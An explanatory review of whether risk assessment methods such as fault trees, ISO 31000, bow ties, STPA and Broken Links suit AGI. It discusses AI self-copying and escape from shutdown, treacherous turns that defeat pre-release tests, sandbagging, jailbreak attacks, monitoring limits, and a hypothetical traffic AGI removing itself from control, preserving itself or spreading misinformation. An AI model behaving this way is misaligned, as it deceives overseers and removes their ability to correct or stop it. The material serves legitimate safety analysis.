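# Risk assessment for artificial general intelligence: whether existing methods are adequate, and what has been proposed instead

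## What a risk assessment does

A risk assessment identifies what could go wrong with a system, judges how likely and how bad it would be, and decides whether that is acceptable. Engineers developed the best-known methods for missiles, aircraft and nuclear reactors, whose parts and purposes they could describe in detail. Researchers disagree about whether the same methods can work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs at least as well as people on most cognitive tasks, and for the general-purpose systems leading up to it.

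Numerical risk assessment began in US missile and space programmes in the early 1960s. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recounts that an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. Because of that result, NASA avoided such calculations until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) after the 1975 Reactor Safety Study and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. PRA estimates the chance of a rare accident by breaking it into smaller events and combining their probabilities.

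Lawmakers and companies have committed to assessing catastrophic risks from AI before anyone has settled how to do it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments developers made at the Seoul AI summit all call for such assessments but leave the method largely undefined. The code of practice for the EU act asks for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those would be. Support for doing the assessments appears broad. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) cites a survey of 51 experts from companies, universities and civil society, 98% of whom agreed that AGI developers should assess risks before deploying a model.

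### Hazard, likelihood, severity and risk

A hazard is a source or state from which harm can come, such as high voltage, a pathogen in a flask or fluid under pressure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places hazards within a wider class of risk sources, which also includes things that are harmless in themselves, such as poor data or confusion over who may take a decision. Likelihood is the chance that something happens. Risk managers, unlike statisticians, use the word as a synonym for probability, and the likelihood they give may be a measured frequency or a judgement expressed in words. Severity is how bad the harm would be, measured in deaths, money or some other unit.

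Risk is the combination of likelihood and severity, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A plant with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills ten people has an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year. So does a plant with a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills ten thousand. Many people would not consider the two plants equally acceptable, which is a reason to report likelihood and severity as well as their product.

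A second widely used definition of risk comes from ISO's general standard *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be a gain as well as a loss. This definition suits business planning better than catastrophic harm, since a developer whose stated objectives were revenue and reputation could follow it faithfully and count harm to strangers only where it affected those objectives, for example through a lawsuit. Ziosi and colleagues build on the structure of ISO 31000 but take their content mainly from a separate safety guide, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people.

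### The steps, followed on a pressure tank

The risk management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) applies to any organisation and any kind of risk. It is guidance, and ISO does not offer it for certification. A third edition, now in draft, will replace the 2018 text. The process has five main steps: set the scope and criteria, identify the risks, analyse them, evaluate them and treat them. Strictly speaking, "risk assessment" covers only identification, analysis and evaluation. Consultation, monitoring and record-keeping continue throughout the process.

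Stamatelatos and colleagues work through in full a classic teaching example that shows what happens at each step. A pump fills a tank from a reservoir in 60 seconds. When the pressure reaches its limit, a pressure switch opens and cuts the current to a relay (an electrically operated switch) that feeds the pump motor, and the pump stops. As a backup, a timer uses a second relay to cut that current if the pump has run for 60 continuous seconds. The tank has an outlet valve for emptying it but no relief valve.

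*Scope and criteria.* The analyst decides what belongs to the system and what counts as unacceptable. In this example, the system includes the tank, the pump and the controls, but not the pipes and wiring. The unwanted event is a rupture of the tank after pumping has started. Suppose the owner will accept at most a one-in-a-million chance that the tank kills somebody during the period under study.

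*Identification.* The hazard is the pressure in the tank. The analyst looks for ways it could do harm. The tank wall may be weak and give way at normal pressure. Or the pump may run too long, either because the contacts of the motor relay have welded shut or because the pressure switch has stuck and its backup has failed. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that students working on this exercise most often jump straight from the rupture to the pressure switch and so miss the motor relay. In the analysis that follows, the relay is by far the largest contributor to the risk of rupture.

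*Analysis.* To estimate the likelihood, the analyst can draw a fault tree, a diagram that works back from one unwanted event to the combinations of causes that would produce it. The unwanted event goes at the top. Beneath it go its immediate causes, then the causes of those, until the branches end in events for which failure data exist. Two kinds of gate join the levels. Under an AND gate every cause must occur for the event above to occur; under an OR gate any one of them is enough. The probabilities follow the same logic:

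- AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)
- OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If A and B are independent, meaning that one occurring does not change the chance of the other, then P(B given A) equals P(B). With P(A) = 0.1 and P(B) = 0.2, the AND gate gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and the OR gate gives 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28. When all the probabilities are small, the subtracted term hardly matters, so analysts usually just add the probabilities.

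For the tank, Stamatelatos and colleagues assume failure probabilities for each part and find five minimal combinations of failures that end in a rupture:

| What fails | Arithmetic | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Motor relay | single failure | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Tank wall | single failure | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pressure switch and timer | 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Pressure switch and the relay that the timer trips | 10⁻⁴ × (3 × 10⁻⁵) | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
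| Pressure switch and start switch | 10⁻⁴ × (3 × 10⁻⁵) | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

The five add up to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 35 in a million. (The handbook gives 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, apparently a mistake.) The motor relay alone accounts for 86% of the total. Fault trees are often like this, with only 10% to 20% of the basic events contributing much to the result. Knowing which events those are can be as useful as knowing the total.

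The probabilities for all three double failures in the table assume that the failures are independent. Suppose instead that damp in the control cabinet corrodes the pressure switch and the timer together, so that whenever the switch fails, the timer fails too. The probability at the AND gate is then 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁸. The chance of a rupture rises almost fourfold, to about 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, and this pair of failures goes from less than 0.1% of the total to about three quarters of it. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that results for systems with backups can be "wildly optimistic" when analysts treat the backups as independent.

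The fault tree stops at the rupture. The analyst can use an event tree for what comes afterwards, working forward from one starting event through the branches that may follow. Suppose, with invented figures, that somebody is in the pump room one tenth of the time and a steel screen fails to stop the fragments in four ruptures out of ten. The worst branch, in which the tank ruptures, the room is occupied and the screen fails, has a probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 × 0.4, or 1.4 in a million. Each figure along a branch must be conditional on everything before it, so the 0.4 must be the probability that the screen fails in a rupture with somebody in the room. A full PRA links many such trees. For a machine like the Space Shuttle, it can contain tens of thousands of accident sequences, with probabilities calculated from hundreds of fault trees.

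In the evaluation step, the analyst compares the result with the criterion. The tank fails because its risk of 1.4 in a million is above the owner's limit of one in a million. However, the margin is much smaller than the uncertainty in the two invented figures.

*Treatment.* The owner now changes the system. A second motor relay, wired so that both relays must stick before the pump runs on, would cut the largest entry in the table from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The chance of a death would fall to about 0.2 in a million, again provided that the relays fail independently, which relays from the same batch may not. Stamatelatos and colleagues see a more serious fault in the backup, which monitors the controls instead of the pressure. They would fit a relief valve and remove the timer. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the word "mitigation" for this step, because "treatment" in ISO's sense also includes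 transferring a risk to someone else or accepting it, and neither makes the harm less likely.

A bow tie diagram shows an event's causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and the barriers on each side. It is in effect a fault tree and an event tree joined at that event. For the tank, the central event is the rupture, and the causes are the stuck motor relay and the stuck pressure switch. The timer is a barrier between the stuck switch and the rupture, but there is no barrier for the stuck relay, because contacts that have welded shut stay shut when the timer cuts the current to the relay. On the right, the steel screen is a barrier between the rupture and the injuries. Koessler and Schuett sketch a bow tie for an AI model that copies itself during or just after training. Possible causes include the model's access to additional hardware and its ability to persuade people to grant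 such access. Barriers on that side include keeping the training machines off outside networks and requiring several people to approve access. On the other side are consequences such as copies that escape the off switch, with automatic detection of copies and an incident response plan as barriers. More elaborate versions add the conditions under which a barrier would stop working. The usual form is quick to draw, partly because it leaves out interactions between causes and between barriers.

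### Two views of how accidents happen

In the tank example, an accident happens only when a part wears out, sticks or cracks and its backup fails too. On this view, safety depends mostly on having reliable parts and enough backups.

The other view is that an accident can happen even when every part works as its designers intended, because the parts interact unsafely. Koessler and Schuett take an example from the developers of system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures to keep a system within safe limits. In an airliner's wheel brakes, the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid function is working. Both brake controllers use that measurement to estimate what the aircraft is doing, so both can be wrong and brake too little. If the crew are relying on the automatic brakes instead of braking manually, the aircraft may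 fail to stop on the runway. A more reliable sensor or a second controller of the same design would not prevent this.

The two views overlap somewhat. Fault tree analysts call it a command fault when a part operates properly but at the wrong moment because it received a wrong signal. They normally trace the signal back to a part that failed. An STPA analyst instead starts from who or what controls each process, and with what information, and asks when a control action would be unsafe. The difference matters for AI because many of the feared accidents involve software, its users, its operators and competing companies together. Koessler and Schuett think fault trees and event trees may be too simple on their own to give much insight into such accidents, though variations of them could still be very useful.

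### AGI, frontier AI and the system around the model

The object of an AGI risk assessment is hard to define. Koessler and Schuett use "AGI" for AI that matches or outperforms people across a broad range of mental work, and note that no definition is universally accepted. An early definition, from Mark Gubrud in 1997, required a system to rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and to be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Older papers on risk often use "AGI" for systems well beyond human level, which are now more commonly called "superintelligence". A probability of catastrophe in one of these papers may therefore refer to a much more powerful system than "AGI" does in a newer paper.

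"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it refers to change with every major release. Some writers use the term more loosely, including Ziosi and colleagues, who treat it as roughly equivalent to "general-purpose" AI, meaning systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then perform a variety of tasks. Under the looser definition, an assessment of frontier AI could cover hundreds of systems rather than a handful.

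A model, the trained network that takes an input and produces an output, also differs from the system around it. Jackson and colleagues argue that most efforts to model risk should address the whole system, which includes the model, its tools, interfaces and scaffolding (the software that calls the model repeatedly and turns its outputs into actions). The same model can answer questions in a chat window for one customer and run commands on a company's servers for another, and the hazards of these uses have little in common. While the analyst of the pressure tank could draw a boundary once and leave the pipes outside it, a developer assessing a frontier model before release has to draw one around a system that other firms will finish building later, in versions the developer may never see.

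## Choosing a method: what the established ones assume

An assessor who cannot define the boundary of a system will also have trouble choosing a method, because every method assumes some knowledge of the system. According to Jackson and colleagues, the main assumption behind PRA is that analysts can broadly say in advance how the system might fail. The engineers of the pressure tank could do that, but researchers disagree about whether anyone can do it for AGI.

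The best-known claim that existing methods are inadequate comes from a systematic review by McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, which concluded that current risk management processes and legal powers are "not fit for purpose" for AGI. The review bases this conclusion on two papers. Nindler (2019) examined the legal and institutional powers of the United Nations, and Bradley (2020) examined ISO 31000, the general standard whose steps the tank example followed. Nindler's subject is treaties and their enforcement, so only Bradley's paper supports the conclusion about risk assessment methods.

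### Bradley's case against ISO 31000

Bradley writes about superintelligence and assumes that somebody will build it within 25 to 50 years. Bradley takes the objective at stake to be humanity's survival and continued progress, which avoids the problem with ISO's definition of risk, and argues that each part of risk assessment fails for a superintelligence.

Nobody has data on what a superintelligence would do. Risk managers usually identify the risks of an unfamiliar project by starting with a stock list and refining it with past records, expert advice and the views of the people affected. In a stock scenario, a hostile AI might gain access to a network, spread to other networks and take control of resources. Bradley grants that a manager could plan well against this, but expects a superintelligence to do something subtler that no person would think of. People also tend to credit machines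 with human qualities such as empathy, even when they know better, and to overrate their own abilities, so the resulting list would mostly describe what a clever and hostile human might do.

*Likelihood and consequence.* Even asteroid strikes have historical records. For reactor accidents that have never happened, engineers can start from a known type of failure and use PRA. Bradley accepts this for reactors, but with a superintelligence engineers would have no known type of failure to start from, so the gap in identifying risks would also affect estimates of their likelihood and severity. ISO 31000 acknowledges that highly uncertain, high-consequence events are hard to quantify and recommends using several techniques together. Bradley replies that the techniques share the same flawed assumptions, so combining them will not help.

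In a common-mode failure, one failure causes others in places that seem unrelated to it. In Bradley's example, a faulty cable in a chemical plant damages unrelated backup equipment. Bradley objects that ISO 31000 tends to follow each risk separately from identification to mitigation and so misses such links.

This objection is weaker than the others. Fault tree analysts have long dealt with shared causes, like the damp in the tank example, and fault trees appear in IEC 31010, the companion standard on assessment techniques. Bradley says Monte Carlo analysis, which recalculates a model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs, could help but is not part of the standard process. By itself it would not help much, because an analyst who doesn't know about the damp and draws the failures independently will get the same over-optimistic answer.

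*Adaptive adversaries.* Bradley thinks risk management works best on static risks, and that capable criminals and determined terrorists regularly get round it by studying the defences. Suppose a model refuses 99% of attempts to extract dangerous instructions, and a separate filter catches 99% of the rest. If the two fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. That figure would be useful if the attempts were accidents, but an attacker who can make 10,000 of them has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once, and an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better.

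A superintelligence would be an adversary of this kind inside the developer's own laboratory. Bradley borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while its release depends on it and stops once it is free. Tests before release would then provide little information. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a system is deceptive at 10%, and honest systems always pass the test. If deceptive systems always pass too, a pass leaves the chance at 10%. If the test caught half of the deceptive systems, a pass would lower it to 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5%.

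### The treachery threat model

Bradley's alternative borrows from criminal threat management, a security approach that focuses on the attacker instead of a list of bad outcomes. Professional criminals and terrorists choose a target, gather intelligence, plan and rehearse, and at each stage there is a chance to stop them. By analogy, Bradley proposes that developers instil human norms in an AI system before it has any meaningful capacity to do harm or deceive them, then watch for signs that it is departing from those norms.

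The developer limits the system's memory, processing power and ability to modify itself, a policy known as "artificial stupidity". Sensors isolated from the system record measures such as power use, processor load and clock speed. A second AI system alerts a person when the readings leave their normal range. That person can redirect the system, block some of its capabilities or switch it off. Bradley also wants safeguards on the person, who might be tempted by the power available to them.

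Bradley suggests that, with enough data, even a simple statistical tool such as a Shewhart chart would detect abnormal readings. The chart flags any reading outside set limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the average. If the readings are independent and follow a normal distribution, about 0.27% of them will fall outside those limits by chance. At one reading per second, that is about 233 false alarms a day. Wider limits would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes.

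A bigger problem is that the sensors may miss deception, since a deceptive answer need not take more electricity to produce than an honest one. A designer who picks power use as the warning sign has already decided how treachery will show itself, which is the identification step that Bradley says nobody can do reliably. Bradley concedes that the interventions still depend on human ways of thinking, that the system may develop faster than people can react, and that there may be no safe way to restart it after a shutdown. The model is a preliminary proposal, and Bradley reports no trial of it.

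### What the systematic review found

McLean and colleagues searched three databases on 26 August 2020 and found 136 records, or 97 after removing duplicates. They screened titles and abstracts, read 17 papers in full and kept 11, then added five from the bibliographies. Of the final 16 papers, eight were philosophical discussions, five used modelling, two assessed current standards or law, and one was a survey of public perceptions.

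The number is small partly because McLean and colleagues included only articles in peer-reviewed journals, although they acknowledge that computer scientists normally publish new research at conferences. Their verdict also covers more systems than Bradley's argument does. They use "AGI" for any system at or above human level, while Bradley is concerned with one that can outwit everybody. A system about as capable as a good engineer might not be able to defeat every safeguard that good engineers had built.

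McLean and colleagues also found that only three of the 16 papers described what the AGI would do. One covered 12 occupations, self-driving vehicles and smart homes, and another covered manufacturing, communication and technology. The third, Bradley's, described the AGI as little more than "malicious". Yet most formal methods of risk assessment need at least a description of the tasks a system performs and the goals it pursues, and the most advanced also need a description of the wider system in which it works. This is as much a fault in the literature on AGI as in the methods, since an analyst given a proper description could begin an assessment. McLean and colleagues recommend more use of systems analysis and formal risk assessment, which suggests that they don't consider such methods unsuitable in principle.

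### What seven techniques need

Koessler and Schuett asked which existing techniques AI companies could use straight away. They began with IEC 31010 and added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, for a total of more than 100. They dropped techniques that cover only risks to the business, neglect rare extreme events or are meant to keep people reliable at routine tasks, along with many designed for hardware. Among the rest, they preferred techniques that can handle interactions between events, combine the views of different people and clarify future developments.

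They ended up with ten methods. Three are for identifying risks: scenario analysis, the fishbone method (a diagram that works back from an unwanted event to its causes, grouped by type) and systematic lists of risk types. Five are for analysing risks: causal mapping, the Delphi technique, cross-impact analysis, bow ties and STPA. The other two, checklists and risk matrices, are for evaluating them. They most strongly recommend the lists of risk types, risk matrices and the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions separately, read one another's anonymous reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds.

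Koessler and Schuett say that the ten techniques will not be sufficient and that companies also need to test their models for dangerous capabilities. They suggest uses for each technique but report no trials. They claim only that companies should not skip the easy step of learning from other industries. Bradley could accept that and still think the techniques would fail against a superintelligence. The two papers are partly about different decisions. A company about to train or release its next model has to assess that model, whether or not the same techniques would work on a much more powerful one.

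Koessler and Schuett left fault trees and two other standard safety engineering methods off the list because they considered them hardware techniques that may be too simple for AI. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team divides a system into elements and lists how each can fail, why, and with what effect. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process to find departures from what the designers intended. For the pressure tank, "more" would lead the team to consider excess pressure, which could cause a rupture.

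AI researchers have proposed using some established methods, including failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects that such proposals often overlook the stage of a system's life for which a technique was intended, or misread its scope and output. Safety engineers rarely write this knowledge down because everyone in their field has it. A team that fills in an FMEA worksheet without it may end up with a long list of harms but no idea how probable they are or which systems they apply to.

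The table below sets out what seven common techniques need and how far frontier AI supplies it.

| Technique | What it needs | Does frontier AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Separate elements, each with a known function and known ways of failing | Partly. Filters, tools and approval steps qualify; the inside of a model does not |
| HAZOP | A clear design intent, so that the team can recognise a departure from it | Only for a specific application, since a general-purpose model has no single intended use |
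| Fault tree | A defined unwanted event, causes that either happen or do not, and probabilities if the tree is to give a number | The event, yes. Many causes are matters of degree, and few have failure data |
| Bow tie | A central event, its causes and consequences, and evidence of how well the barriers work | Enough to draw the diagram. Most barriers are too new to have a track record |
| STPA | A map of who or what controls each process, and with what feedback | Largely, within one company. Much less when other firms adapt and resell the model |
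| Delphi technique | Well-informed experts and precise questions | Usually, though outside experts may lack confidential details about the model |
| Risk matrix | Ratings of severity and likelihood at a consistent level of detail | Ratings based on judgement, yes. Ratings based on data, seldom |

The choice of method depends largely on whether the analyst is examining the model or the system around it. A trained network contains a vast number of weights, and nobody can write down what each one is for and how it might fail, the way an engineer can for a relay. The surrounding software is more conventional. For example, a filter that screens requests has a definite job and can fail in two obvious ways, by letting a dangerous request through or by blocking a harmless one.

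Koessler and Schuett wrote that companies should reconsider the hardware techniques if AI became part of critical infrastructure, or if developers began using one AI system to keep another, dangerous one in check. Ziosi and colleagues now describe specialised safety models that screen conversations with other models for hazardous content and for attempts to get round the safeguards. Companies should arguably now reconsider the hardware techniques for that part of the system.

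Drawing a bow-tie diagram is much easier than finding out whether its barriers work. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example whose consequences run from an AI system pursuing its own goals to a global catastrophe. The barriers include human oversight, planned responses to incidents and a coordinated international shutdown. An analyst can list all three in a few minutes, but there is no record from which to estimate how often an international shutdown would succeed.

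Risk matrices have a different weakness, which is that a risk's priority can depend on how broadly it is defined. The user rates each risk for severity and likelihood, and its position in the grid gives its priority. Suppose a company gives top priority to any severe harm with an annual probability above 5%. An AI-assisted attack on a hospital, rated at 8%, would qualify. If another team split the same risk into four types of attack at 2% each, none of them would. Koessler and Schuett therefore advise describing all the risks in a matrix at a similar level of detail. Where likelihood is too uncertain, they suggest rating vulnerability instead, mainly by asking whether controls exist and how well they work. This partly answers Bradley, because it requires no probability, but raters still need some idea of what the controls have to withstand.

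### The dispute in 2026

Bradley assumed that AI developers probably followed something like ISO 31000 already. Bradley reasoned that AI development resembles an IT project and that a leading project management handbook takes its risk process from the standard, but admitted that very little research had been published on what developers actually did.

Bradley worried that developers would trust the standard too much, but more recent evidence points the other way. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers mostly decide whether a risk is acceptable by using capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they promise extra safeguards. Established practice sets the limit in terms of harm. A capability threshold leaves out much of what determines the harm, such as who might misuse the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Ziosi and colleagues are concerned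 that new safety practices depart from established risk management and may even undermine it.

They go through each stage of risk management and sort the open problems they find into three types. Some reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus, for example on how to design tests that stay valid and reproducible as models improve. Others arise because frontier AI conflicts with established risk management. For instance, it is hard to draw a boundary around a system that other firms will finish. The rest are implementation failures, where a sound approach exists but organisations do not apply it properly. Most organisations, for example, do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

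Ziosi and colleagues label 18 problems as conflicts with established risk management, 12 as failures of implementation and 8 as lacking consensus. Five of those eight concern risk analysis, the stage at which assessors test a system and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. These totals should not be read as a score because, as they point out, an area with few listed problems may be one that nobody understands well enough to say what the problems are. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, they label the difficulty of measuring risk in a comparable way as a failure of implementation, but it could also be labeled as lacking consensus, since developers use different baselines and have not agreed on a common one.

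Even so, the classification is more useful than a single verdict of adequate or inadequate. About a third of the problems are failures to do things that risk managers already know how to do, and companies could start on those without waiting for a new theory of risk. If Bradley were right about today's systems, nearly all the problems would instead be conflicts with the method itself.

### Which of Bradley's objections have weakened

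*Identification* has become easier because assessors now have systems to examine and no longer have to start from imagination alone. Developers can test a model for skill in offensive hacking or for sandbagging, which is deliberately underperforming on tests. Public databases also collect incident reports.

But the evidence has gaps. Ziosi and colleagues note that incident databases depend largely on voluntary reports and overrepresent events that attract publicity. Testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will, so a model may fail a test despite having the ability. Companies also look more closely at a model's capabilities than at how people will use it and what it will have access to. Bradley's objection still applies to harms that nobody has seen or thought of. Ziosi and colleagues classify the search for unprecedented events as a conflict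 with established risk management.

The objection about *likelihood* has weakened for some harms but hardly at all for others. Criminals were attacking computer networks long before they had AI, so an analyst can start with attacks carried out without AI and estimate what difference AI makes. Ziosi and colleagues cite a project that has done this in nine models of cyber risk, though whether such estimates can be validated is disputed. Nothing comparable is available for loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. Bradley's point that there are no historical data still applies there.

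Developers can now learn something about *consequences* from how people use their products. But they often assess a model early, and many harms appear only after other firms have built it into their own products. Some harms build up over months of separate conversations, and tests based on short exchanges are likely to miss them.

*Common-mode failures* have become a more serious concern, although Bradley's complaint about how the methods handle them was the weakest of the set. Firms in many sectors adapt and reuse the same models, so an attacker's prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may work on both a bank's customer service system and a hospital's record system. The bank's and the hospital's risk registers would list these failures as separate risks. A fault tree could represent the shared cause, but only if the analyst knew that both systems depended on the same model. According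 to Ziosi and colleagues, there is no standard way to list such dependencies.

The objection about *adaptive adversaries* has not weakened. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on production models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They also review "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove harmful capabilities from a trained model. These methods suppress the capabilities in most situations, but attackers can easily restore them with certain prompts or further training.

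Safety engineers prefer to make a product safe by design, then to add guards, and only then to give warnings and instructions, because safety built into the design is likely to last. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent to safe design is keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Ziosi and colleagues report emerging evidence that this can robustly keep knowledge of complex subjects in science and engineering out of a model, but that it does not work for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. An engineer therefore cannot tell how well a safeguard will hold from its place in the ranking alone.

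The attackers in the competition were trying to defeat the models from outside. Their success supports Bradley's general point that an intelligent opponent will find a way round fixed defences. There is less evidence for the more specific prediction that an AI system will itself be that opponent, although Ziosi and colleagues warn that more capable models may undermine the accuracy of the tests used on them, particularly when the models act as agents.

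Bradley's general idea of constant monitoring has held up better than the details of the proposal. Researchers have developed ways to monitor hardware activity, as Bradley suggested, but also users, the text going into and out of a model, its internal representations and its written reasoning. Together, these provide far more information than clock speed does. Ziosi and colleagues caution, however, that monitoring mainly detects problems. It reduces risk only if an alarm reliably leads somebody to act in time, and the signals may become less reliable as models and users adapt to each other. They treat monitoring as one of many risk mitigation controls within the kind of process that Bradley wanted to replace.

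## Listing the hazards of a system with no fixed task

The analyst of the pressure tank began by describing what the tank was for, how it worked and who might be standing near it. Most methods of identifying hazards begin this way, because hazards are easiest to recognise when the analyst knows what the system should do and who nearby could be hurt if it does something else. A general-purpose AI system has no fixed task or setting, and its developer cannot foresee every use customers will find for it.

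Researchers have tried two approaches to this problem. Some specialists in human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together, describe a hypothetical AGI with a particular job and analyse that system. Others leave the job open and examine the features of the AI system itself, such as what it can do, what it knows and what it has access to.

### An imaginary traffic manager

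*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical AGI called MILTON that runs the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. The state government owns it and gives it four goals: safety, efficiency, environmental sustainability and economic performance. MILTON controls autonomous vehicles, electronic signs and surveillance systems, but it shares the roads with cyclists, pedestrians and human drivers. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it. This detail addresses a criticism in the earlier systematic review, also led by McLean, that few papers on AGI described what the system would do.

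The team analysed MILTON with a method called Broken Links. It extends Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), which represents an organisation as a set of networks. The method has four steps:

1. Draw three networks: the tasks and how they depend on one another, the agents (people, machines and organisations) and who communicates with whom, and the pieces of information they use.
2. Combine the networks by writing beside each link between tasks or agents the information that has to pass along it.
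3. Break the links one at a time and ask what would follow if a given piece of information did not arrive.
4. Sort the resulting risks by what they threaten.

MILTON's networks contained five main tasks, 33 agents and 41 pieces of information. One link carries crash and injury data from MILTON to vehicle manufacturers. If it breaks, manufacturers do not learn how their cars fail to protect people, and later models are no safer. Another carries MILTON's plans to its human controllers. If it breaks, the controllers cannot check the plans against what they programmed and may lose control of the system.

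McLean and colleagues found 363 risks, of which 141 came from links between tasks and 222 from links between agents. The categories in the table overlap because one broken link can make the roads both slower and more dangerous.

| What the risk threatens or involves | Task links | Agent links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
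| Design | – | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| MILTON removing itself from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| MILTON preserving itself | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The total of 363 depends partly on how finely the team divided the system. If crash data is missing from six links, that counts as six risks, and a team that merged some of the 41 pieces of information would have counted fewer. The list also has no probabilities or severities, so the 21 risks involving human control, about 6% of the total, could account for nearly all of the danger.

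McLean and colleagues point out that earlier work on AGI risk had not identified public relations risks, and that public distrust might force the government to remove MILTON. The team found these risks because it had to list everything a traffic authority does, and someone thinking about AGI in general would probably have missed them.

Broken Links finds only the hazards of missing information. A link that carries false crash data is still intact. The team also left out the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet, and links between agents other than MILTON, such as those between government and drivers. (The published statistics give 546 links among the 33 agents, which does not fit that description. If every link ran to or from MILTON, there could be at most 64.)

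Some of the most alarming possibilities in the paper arise when the links are working properly. The team noticed from the finished networks that MILTON would reach cyclists and pedestrians mainly through apps and social media. It might therefore spread misinformation to get human drivers off the roads, or lobby governments and insurers to make driving harder.

After three online workshops to invent the system, six of the eight researchers drew the networks in a two-day workshop, and the other two reviewed the result. One analyst then broke the links in the networks, a second reviewed that work, and the rest read and revised it. Nobody outside the team validated the networks or the risks. McLean and colleagues explain that no experts on AGI traffic managers exist. That is true, but an experienced traffic controller could have checked much of the network. They describe their list as only a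 subset of the possible risks.

### The combat aircraft

The same eight researchers began their study of an imaginary AGI-based uncrewed combat aircraft with a related method called Broken Nodes. It is based on Work Domain Analysis, which describes a system by its purposes instead of by a sequence of actions. The analyst draws a hierarchy with the system's purposes at the top, followed by the values by which people judge its success, then its functions, then the processes and physical objects that make those functions possible. Lines connect each item to the items it serves above and those it relies on below. The analyst then supposes that one item fails and follows the lines to see what else is affected. For example, the value "avoid civilian deaths" might fail while the function "destroy the target" still worked, so the aircraft would complete its mission in a way its commanders would not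 have accepted.

*It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022) concluded from this analysis that poor performance was a less critical risk than the AGI pursuing its goals at the expense of other values, or becoming too intelligent for people to manage. *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then applied both Broken Nodes and Broken Links to the aircraft and sorted the risks into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, superintelligence, over-control and enfeeblement (usually meaning that people lose skills and judgement by depending on machines). It judged that existing defence design processes could manage most of the performance risks. Conventional safety management had never had to deal with goal alignment or superintelligence.

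It is hard to tell how much of this came from the method. These researchers had reviewed literature that already listed misaligned goals and escape from human control among the main risks, so they would naturally think of those risks when asking what follows from a broken node. The aircraft studies do show that such concerns can be tied to particular functions of a particular machine, which is more useful to a designer than a general warning.

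In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) evaluated Broken Links, STPA and a third method, Net-HARMS, on other systems. They measured whether people found the same risks when they repeated an analysis, and how well those risks matched a reference list. All three methods scored weak to moderate on both measures, with no statistically significant differences between them. Two of the researchers, Stanton and Salmon, also worked on MILTON and the aircraft.

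Dallat and Salmon tested Net-HARMS further in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. Individual participants did poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled everyone's analyses. Experts also reviewed the "false alarms", which were risks that participants identified but that weren't on the reference list, and judged that some might be credible. So a low score can partly reflect gaps in the reference list.

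Pooling requires several people to do the analysis separately. In the MILTON study, one person broke the links and the others read the results. This is a weaker check because a reviewer tends to think about what is already written down. Salmon, in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, acknowledges that methods of this kind generally lack evidence of reliability and validity.

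### Starting from the features of the AI system

The inventors of an imaginary system can give it a fixed task, but a developer about to release a general-purpose model cannot do so without ignoring most of what customers will use it for. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework, PRA for AI, that does not need a fixed task.

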